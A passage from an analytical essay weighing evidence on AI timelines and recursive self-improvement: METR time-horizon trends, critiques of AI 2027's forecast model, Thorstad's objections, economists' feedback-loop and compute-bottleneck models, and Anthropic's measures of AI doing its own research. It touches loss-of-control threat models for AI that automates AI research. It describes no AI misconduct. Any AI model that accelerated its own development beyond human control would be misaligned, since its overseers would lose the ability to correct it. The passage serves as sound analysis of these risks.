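Automatic checking is also central to the complaint that METR's tasks are unlike real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, few require the AI to economise on a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin also argues that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, drawn from its staff's peers. If those people worked slowly, every time horizon METR calculated from their times is too long.

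A constant error of this kind has a limited effect on a forecast. If all the horizons were ten times too long, each forecast date would be 3.3 doublings later, or about thirteen months at the four-month rate, and the trend would be just as steep. The effect is much larger if the gap between the benchmark and real work is widening.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's time horizons on real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, using figures that AI companies published about their own research. In November 2026 he put the 80 per cent horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes inside Google and sixteen inside OpenAI, after an upward adjustment to the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some difference, because its human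 times come from generally skilled programmers and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The horizon would have to double 9.3 times to grow from sixteen minutes to a working month, which would take until late 2029 if it doubled every four months and until early 2032 if it doubled every 207 days.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. OpenAI's figures look better for defenders at lower success rates. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October thus did better on the longer tasks than agents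 in March did on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Interpolating between the four figures gives roughly two doublings, which is close to METR's pace.

Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at longer tasks but are still careless on short ones. OpenAI also warned that researchers had changed which tasks they give the agents, and this may explain part of the gain (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

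The success rates behind these averages vary widely by kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but in only 35 per cent of those to launch one and 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. These results cast some doubt on OpenAI's claim in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that usually fails at a day's work may still complete some three-day tasks, but few employers would consider it dependable. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

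Judgement seems to be the larger obstacle. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to a choice between research directions, whose merit may not be clear for a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

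There are early signs that AI is beginning to contribute ideas to AI research. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one of them credited it with key insights. Researchers in later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named. These are a small group's accounts of their own work, and they describe a useful collaborator. The timing premise requires AI that can take over most of the research, and on this evidence no such system existed at that time.

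### Could the trend slow down?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate because the models write a small piece of text at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of leading the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand and the answer has 5,000 pieces, that probability is less than 1 per cent.

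METR's data can be used to test this. A constant rate of fatal errors would make the 50 per cent horizon about 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon. For the model in the worked example the ratio is 5.2, so the success rate falls more slowly with task length than LeCun's formula implies. The formula leaves out that agents run their code and repair it when it fails. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also raise the ratio, so the test isn't decisive. The strongest evidence against the argument is that horizons have grown from minutes to days with no change in how the models write. LeCun's wider complaint, that a system trained on text lacks a model of the physical world, applies more to robots than to AI research, nearly all of which takes place on computers.

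Slower growth in computing power, or compute, is a better reason to expect the trend to slow. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model the horizon as depending on training compute and the quality of algorithms. Improving algorithms takes experiments, which also use compute. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, their model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore double the horizon's doubling time, and the 23 months in the table would become 46. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they found that AI could reach 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than a straight extrapolation suggests.

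Their result depends on assuming that algorithms cannot keep improving at the old rate without more compute. Defenders who expect AI to improve the algorithms reject this assumption. METR reported some evidence for the defenders on 5 November, after four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should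 they be?* (2026) reports.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, made a related prediction. It estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning from a low base, and could not keep multiplying it once it made up a sizeable share of their total compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November, though it may yet come in 2027.

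### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027*'s forecast of superhuman programmers by 2027 depended on a model that assumed more than a steady trend. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the computational physicist and blogger titotal (2025), objected mainly to the shape of future progress that the model assumed.

The model simulates thousands of times how long the time horizon will take to grow from its present length to the length assumed necessary for a "superhuman coder". In some runs the horizon doubles at a constant rate. In a large share of the others, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 months, the one after that takes 3.24, and the total after *n* doublings is 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months. This total never passes 40, however large *n* becomes, so the horizon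 reaches infinity 40 months after the start.

The present state of AI then makes little difference to the date. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a working month from three starting points, two of them unrealistically low.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 38 months | 25 months |
| 15 seconds | 61 months | 32 months |
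| 15 milliseconds | 101 months | 37 months |

Making today's AI 60,000 times worse adds more than five years to the steady forecast but only one year to the accelerating one. The accelerating forecast's date therefore comes mostly from the length of the first doubling and the 10 per cent, and hardly from the data. The authors chose the 10 per cent by judgement.

titotal also ran the curve backwards and found that it fitted METR's historical figures badly. The model then added a further speed-up for the help AI would give to research, so even the runs labelled exponential bent upwards.

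The authors argued for some acceleration. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so the later doublings may require fewer new skills than the early ones. And an AI that matched people on projects of every length would have no finite horizon, so the curve must shoot upwards at some point if such an AI ever exists. This is a fair case for a curve that bends upwards at some point, but not for one that starts bending now, at 10 per cent per doubling.

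Eli Lifland, who led the forecast, checked titotal's article before publication and had released an improved model that June. Titotal thought the new model met some of the objections but left most of them unanswered. Lifland replied that forecasts of this kind have to rest on some model, and that publishing the least bad one available lets others see the reasoning and correct it. That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't justify the confidence many readers placed in its dates.

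Progress in 2025 also fell short of the forecasts in *AI 2027*. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that METR had estimated GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes that August. One commenter replied that *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve required four hours by the end of the year. Another pointed out that scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, stood at 75 per cent when the scenario required 85. But Mythos Preview reached three to four hours early in 2026, so the horizon was only months behind the forecast.

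In February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded the predictions for 2025 in their scenario, *AI 2027*. The measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, events that the scenario places in mid-2027 would come in the autumn of 2028. Kokotajlo had by then moved his own forecast later. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he moved it earlier again and wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is himself alarmed, thinks this goes too far. His *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Kokotajlo's forecast has moved by years in each direction within twenty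 months, so any single date from it is best treated as provisional.

### Who has been wrong

Sceptics have a worse record than defenders of predicting how AI will do on tests. As described above, Marcus and Pinker expected simple failures of reasoning to persist in larger models, but they did not. Models have improved even faster on tests designed to be hard. ARC-AGI-3 places an AI in unfamiliar games whose rules it must work out by playing, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The gap between those two scores, from the same day, shows that a result can depend heavily on the software around a model.

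The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, on a corrected version of the set. By November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had produced a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and successful forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

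Some people who worry about AI have underestimated it too. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who takes fast scenarios seriously, expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that range.

Nearly all the failed sceptical forecasts were about problems with checkable answers, and the sceptics' best remaining evidence is about work that lacks such answers. This evidence could reflect a lasting limit of present methods, or a delay of a year or two like the earlier ones. METR's evaluation-design task offers a way to tell which. If horizons on checkable tasks double every four months, they will grow eightfold by November 2027. If METR's staff still have no use for AI-designed evaluations by then, horizons will look like a poor guide to research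 ability. If the staff have started using them, the sceptics will have lost their strongest argument about timing.

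## Would AI research done by AI keep accelerating?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not establish whether each improvement is harder to find than the last, so an AI that took over most AI research would not by itself prove him right. Whether research kept accelerating would depend on whether the AI's research ability grew faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

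Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the last, and the first takes a year to design its successor. If each successor takes three times as much work as the one before, the intervals between generations are 1 year, 1.5 and 2.25, so progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster. If each takes only one and a half times as much work, the intervals are 1 year, 0.75 and 0.56, and they total less than four years however many generations follow. Good gave no reason to expect the second case rather than the first.

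The feedback premise needs something like the second case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists, calls this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for capability that reaches infinity in finite time. The catastrophe argument needs the acceleration to last only until AI is far beyond the human level.

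### Thorstad's five objections

David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University makes the fullest philosophical case against the premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

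He first argues that growth of this kind is extraordinary, so those who predict it need extraordinary evidence. A quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Rapid growth also tends to end. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to a period of accelerating growth, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but the actual population is a little over eight billion.

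This counts heavily against Bostrom's "fast" takeoff, which takes minutes, hours or days. It counts less against the feedback premise, because a much shorter burst of growth could be dangerous. An AI research programme that did twenty years of work in two and then levelled off would not be a singularity in Thorstad's sense, but governments would have had only two years to respond to it.

His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first and later ones take days. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.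 Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove this difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder for any researcher.

Bottlenecks are a separate obstacle. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. How much bottlenecks limit AI research depends largely on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power.

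Physical limits could also slow the acceleration. The best chips use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These limits apply much more to hardware than to software. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Thorstad replies that software improvement must have a limit too, which is surely right, but nobody knows how close it is.

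The last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He invited defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows steady exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had done so.

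METR's time horizon, published the year after his paper, is a fair candidate. But the exchange also shows how much the answer depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning rise exponentially. An argument about the shape of a curve needs some way to keep its conclusion from depending on the units.

### Bostrom's growth assumptions

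Thorstad also disputes an argument for an intelligence explosion by the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing was only modestly more intelligent than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

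Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a more detailed version, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimisation power", the skilled effort put into design, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Once a system does its own design work, its optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that the next unit takes half as much effort once the system is twice as intelligent.

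He justified this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and asked readers to suppose that systems double in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad rejects both parts of this supposition because capacity is not intelligence, for the reasons above, and the effort was far from constant.

Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Programmers could simplify a computer emulation of a brain so that it ran faster, an AI could absorb the contents of the Library of Congress, and hardware would improve. Thorstad accepts that all this might happen but expects only limited gains from it. Experience since 2014 supports him on the second point, since developers have trained models on much of what people have written, and the models are very capable but not superintelligent. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software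 insight, or a shift towards general reasoning, could set off an intelligence explosion. Thorstad thinks this restates the hypothesis without adding evidence.

Thorstad argues persuasively that neither philosopher had shown an explosion to be likely, but to show that it is unlikely, a critic has to know how quickly the ideas run out.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In its leading example, computer chips, Thorstad reports that research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because, by 2014, the industry was putting about eighteen times as much effort into each doubling of chip density.

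The same figures also show how much progress the extra effort produced, which critics usually leave out. (The calculations in this paragraph are not Thorstad's.) One doubling every two years makes about 21 doublings over those 43 years, while an eighteenfold rise in effort is just over four. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of the number of transistors. Returns did diminish, but only mildly, as each new doubling took only about 14 per cent more effort than the last. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, the growing difficulty would have been far too small to stop an explosion.

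Measurements of AI systems doing research give mixed evidence on whether such research would keep accelerating. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company's models speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

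METR ran a similar test on NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. An AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The contrast is probably because many people had already searched the NanoGPT code for improvements, as they have the code of the leading AI companies. The METR result comes from a single run of one agent, so it is suggestive at most.

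### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues express the dispute as one inequality. Their model has a loop with three links, each with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent.

The first link runs from research effort to better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute. Research effort, *R*, combines human researchers, AI agents and the compute used in experiments. If *A* improves by *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*) per year, its growth rate is *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*). Here *λ* describes how much extra discovery comes from extra effort, and *β* describes how fast discovery gets harder. The growth rate holds steady when the rise in effort exactly offsets the rise in difficulty, which happens when *λ* times the growth rate of effort equals *β* times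 the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio *λ*/*β*, called the return to research, is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so economists can estimate it without knowing *λ* or *β*. For chips, by the calculation above, it is about five.

Better algorithms then make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. These are the other two links. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop:

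return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

If algorithms improve by 1 per cent and the loop strength is 0.5, the resulting gain in research effort improves them by a further 0.5 per cent, then 0.25, and the gains shrink towards zero. If the strength is above 1, each gain is bigger than the last and the acceleration sustains itself. The units used to measure capability appear once on each side of the multiplication and cancel, so the problem with chess ratings does not arise.

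A loop above 1 today can fall below 1 later, as easy improvements run out or some other input becomes scarce. The loop can also be above 1 for the abilities that AI research needs while other abilities lag behind.

### What the numbers give

To calculate the return to research, the paper uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Research staff at the leading companies and the supply of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1, much lower than for chips. The paper uses a value of 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

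Nobody has measured the remaining term directly, so the paper calculates the value at which acceleration would become self-sustaining, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

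The paper then makes a rough estimate of the actual loop strength. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, or 0.087 in the logarithms used in the model. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Staff would have needed a nearly twelvefold gain for the loop strength to reach 1.

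The paper also lists an existing estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. His figure covers every stage of a model's development, while the threefold figure covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage. Only the rate of algorithmic progress and the uplift vary in the table. Of these results, only the 0.56 comes from the paper.

| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
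|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Twelvefold | 1.01 | 2.12 |

Replacing one published estimate with another is enough to turn a loop that dies out into one that sustains itself, and then halving the uplift reverses the result. Critics who cite 0.56 as proof that no explosion is coming, and defenders who cite 1.18 as proof that one is, claim far more than the numbers can support.

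The tenfold figure does fit poorly with the other values. At 6.5, tenfold better algorithms should add about 15 ECI points a year. Training compute should add another nine if it grows fourfold a year, the low end of its long-run trend. That makes 24 points a year, but Anthropic's models gained only 16 in more than a year. Threefold progress with the same compute growth would give about 16. Compute may have grown much more slowly since 2024, but data for that period are scarce. If it hasn't, anyone who accepts tenfold progress has to lower the 6.5 to about 4.3 to fit 16 points a year, which reduces the loop strength in the fourfold row to about 0.8.

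The uplift is the input with the weakest evidence. It comes from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers produced answers between 1.4 and 2. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already complained that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

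Quadrupling researchers' productivity also doesn't quadruple the whole laboratory's, because much of the money goes on compute. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. The authors themselves measure an input's effect on output by its share of spending. By that measure, quadrupling labour multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, and the loop strength falls to about 0.19.

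The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the early points probably contributed less than the recent ones, which favours the defenders. If the uplift was only 1.5 at the halfway mark, each of the last eight points raised productivity by 13 per cent, which puts the loop at about 0.8 and rising. Cunningham and colleagues think it likely that this term is increasing. Two of them, writing informally for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

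### If AI did all the research

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept much of the critics' account of past progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite them among those who find that past algorithmic progress did not sustain its own acceleration. But Eth and Davidson reply that automation would add a feedback loop that was missing in the past. Better algorithms don't produce more human researchers, but they may produce more AI researchers once AI systems do the research.

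In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research those chips can do. The last two links then multiply to 1, so whether progress becomes explosive depends only on the return to research. That return is 1 with threefold progress a year, which is exactly the threshold, and 2.1 with tenfold progress, which is well above it. This case leaves out the compute that experiments need, and much of the remaining disagreement between economists is about that compute. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some kinds of progress need little experimental compute. Many improvements made after a model's initial training come mainly from clever people thinking of new ways to use an existing system, and abundant AI labour could produce many more of these improvements without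 many more chips.

Davidson returned to the question in April 2026 with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, in a paper on when automated AI research produces explosive growth. They model several loops at once. For example, a more capable AI earns its developer more money, which buys more chips. Under the simplifying assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues adopt, the strengths of these loops add up, so a software loop of 0.56 would need only another 0.44 from revenue and investment loops to reach 1. Those loops are slower, because factories and power stations take years to build, but any argument that considers only the software loop is weaker for ignoring them.

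Full automation could also speed up progress greatly without an explosion. Suppose it immediately multiplies research effort by ten, while the return to research is 1 and the loop strength stays at 0.56, perhaps because experiments still take time. Tenfold effort eventually makes algorithms ten times better, equivalent to 2.1 years of progress at the old rate. That progress increases research effort, which leads to a further 0.56 times as much progress, then 0.56 times that, and so on. The total is 2.1/(1 − 0.56), or nearly five years of extra progress. Most of it comes soon after the change, and then progress returns to its old pace.

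Five years of AI progress packed into a much shorter time would not be explosive by the economists' definition, but it might be bad enough for anyone worried about losing control of AI. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's risk report, arguing that it overlooked how much AI research could speed up before full automation.

### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic publishes the most direct figures on how much research its models do. In September 2026 it introduced an R&D Automation Index, which grades tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at or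 above AL3, where AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and none was at AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude, Anthropic's own model, investigated how people and AI had carried out each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade. An AI might overrate AI's contribution, but a constant bias could hardly produce a rise from 1 per cent to 26 per cent if the true contribution had stayed the same.

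The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes, which is what the feedback premise is about. If the 26 per cent had once taken 26 per cent of the staff's time and now took none, and nothing else had changed, the same people would finish everything only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller, since supervision takes time.

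Anthropic's other measures have similar limits. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. To test judgement, it took 129 moments when a researcher had made an unhelpful choice and asked its models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the best model of five months earlier. Anthropic chose the moments because the human had done badly, so the result shows that the models improved but is weak evidence on whether their judgement is better than people's.

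Whether all this has made AI improve faster has to be measured separately, and the estimates changed during 2026. In the spring, the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* argued from capability scores that Mythos Preview might mark the start of a faster trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration. In September, Anthropic found that its pace had not undergone a sustained doubling. By November, METR had estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up. According to a summary by the science-communication group Globaia, METR used Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, and its estimate is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

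Ramez Naam had asked in September where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, research effort responds only weakly to capability. Models could keep gaining index points while their help with actual research barely grew, and the loop would stay well below 1. The rise in OpenAI's success rates by October counts against that reading. His point that companies have been spending more is stronger, because acceleration that comes from growing inputs is by definition not self-sustaining. METR ruled out training compute as the cause at Anthropic, but that is only one of those inputs. Another is the compute used to run coding agents, which OpenAI says grew a hundredfold as a share of its research compute in six months.

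METR's factor of 1.9 is less dramatic than it sounds, because in the economists' model even a loop weaker than 1 speeds progress up. If outside inputs grow steadily, a loop of strength *s* eventually makes AI improve 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as it would with no loop. (This, too, is a calculation from the model, not a result in the paper.) The calibrated strength of 0.56 gives a factor of 2.3, fairly close to METR's 1.9, which corresponds to a strength of 0.47. A threefold acceleration would take a strength of only two-thirds. When METR surveyed forecasters in August 2025, the median chance they gave of such an acceleration by 2029 was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with strong forecasting records.

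The first year of a self-sustaining acceleration could also produce a near-doubling. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. The two cases should become distinguishable over time. If the loop is below 1 and has stopped strengthening, Anthropic's pace will settle at some multiple of the old one. If the pace keeps climbing while its staff and compute grow no faster than before, the loop is still getting stronger and may have passed 1. To tell which is happening, outsiders would need to know how much each laboratory spends on researchers, experiments and running its own AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

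## What could hold back automated AI research?

A company running a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, data to train the next model, and a way to tell good results from bad ones. Critics of the feedback premise expect at least one of these to run short. The effect of a shortage would depend on how well plentiful machine labour can substitute for the scarce input, which economists model with a standard formula.

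### A thousand times the labour on the same chips

The formula, called the constant-elasticity production function, combines two inputs into one output. With research labour *L* and experimental compute *K*, research output is

(γ × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near zero, the scarcer input limits output. For example, a bus company with forty buses gains nothing by hiring a thousand extra drivers. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

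Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights. Labour then rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a thousandfold rise in labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

Economists call labour and compute complements when σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. Only complements limit how much extra machine labour can increase research, and the limit depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, no amount of machine labour can more than double research, but if σ is 0.9, it could multiply research several hundred times. Showing that labour and compute are complements is therefore not enough to show that the acceleration would be small.

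### What four companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of AI companies. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it will buy much more compute per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to wages. They collected 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and estimated compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

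Their first model counts raw computing power. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and compute per employee rose even faster. The model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably could not replace it with more researchers. This model estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean almost no substitution.

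Which of the two results holds therefore depends on whether researchers need bigger experiments as models grow, and these data cannot settle that. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much compute each company used for research, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant. If the true ratio changed, both estimates could be off, and the second could be badly off, because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

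One of their checks, which calculates the price of compute differently, lowers the first model's estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar, although it changes labour and compute from substitutes to complements. At 0.89, with equal weights, a thousandfold rise in labour would still raise output about sixteenfold. Any such calculation goes far beyond the data, since no company has had a thousand times as many researchers per chip.

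Defenders reply that better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully and run smaller ones. The second model includes a term for the gain from smaller runs. If a researcher can predict how an idea will work at full size from a run a thousandth as large, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. The term does not affect whether an explosion occurs as long as AI is no better than people at such predictions. But if AI researchers got a hundred times as many useful experiments out of the same chips, output in the table's first row would rise about 180-fold instead of twofold. The strength of the compute bottleneck therefore depends partly on a research skill that AI might improve.

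### Algorithms that need bigger computers

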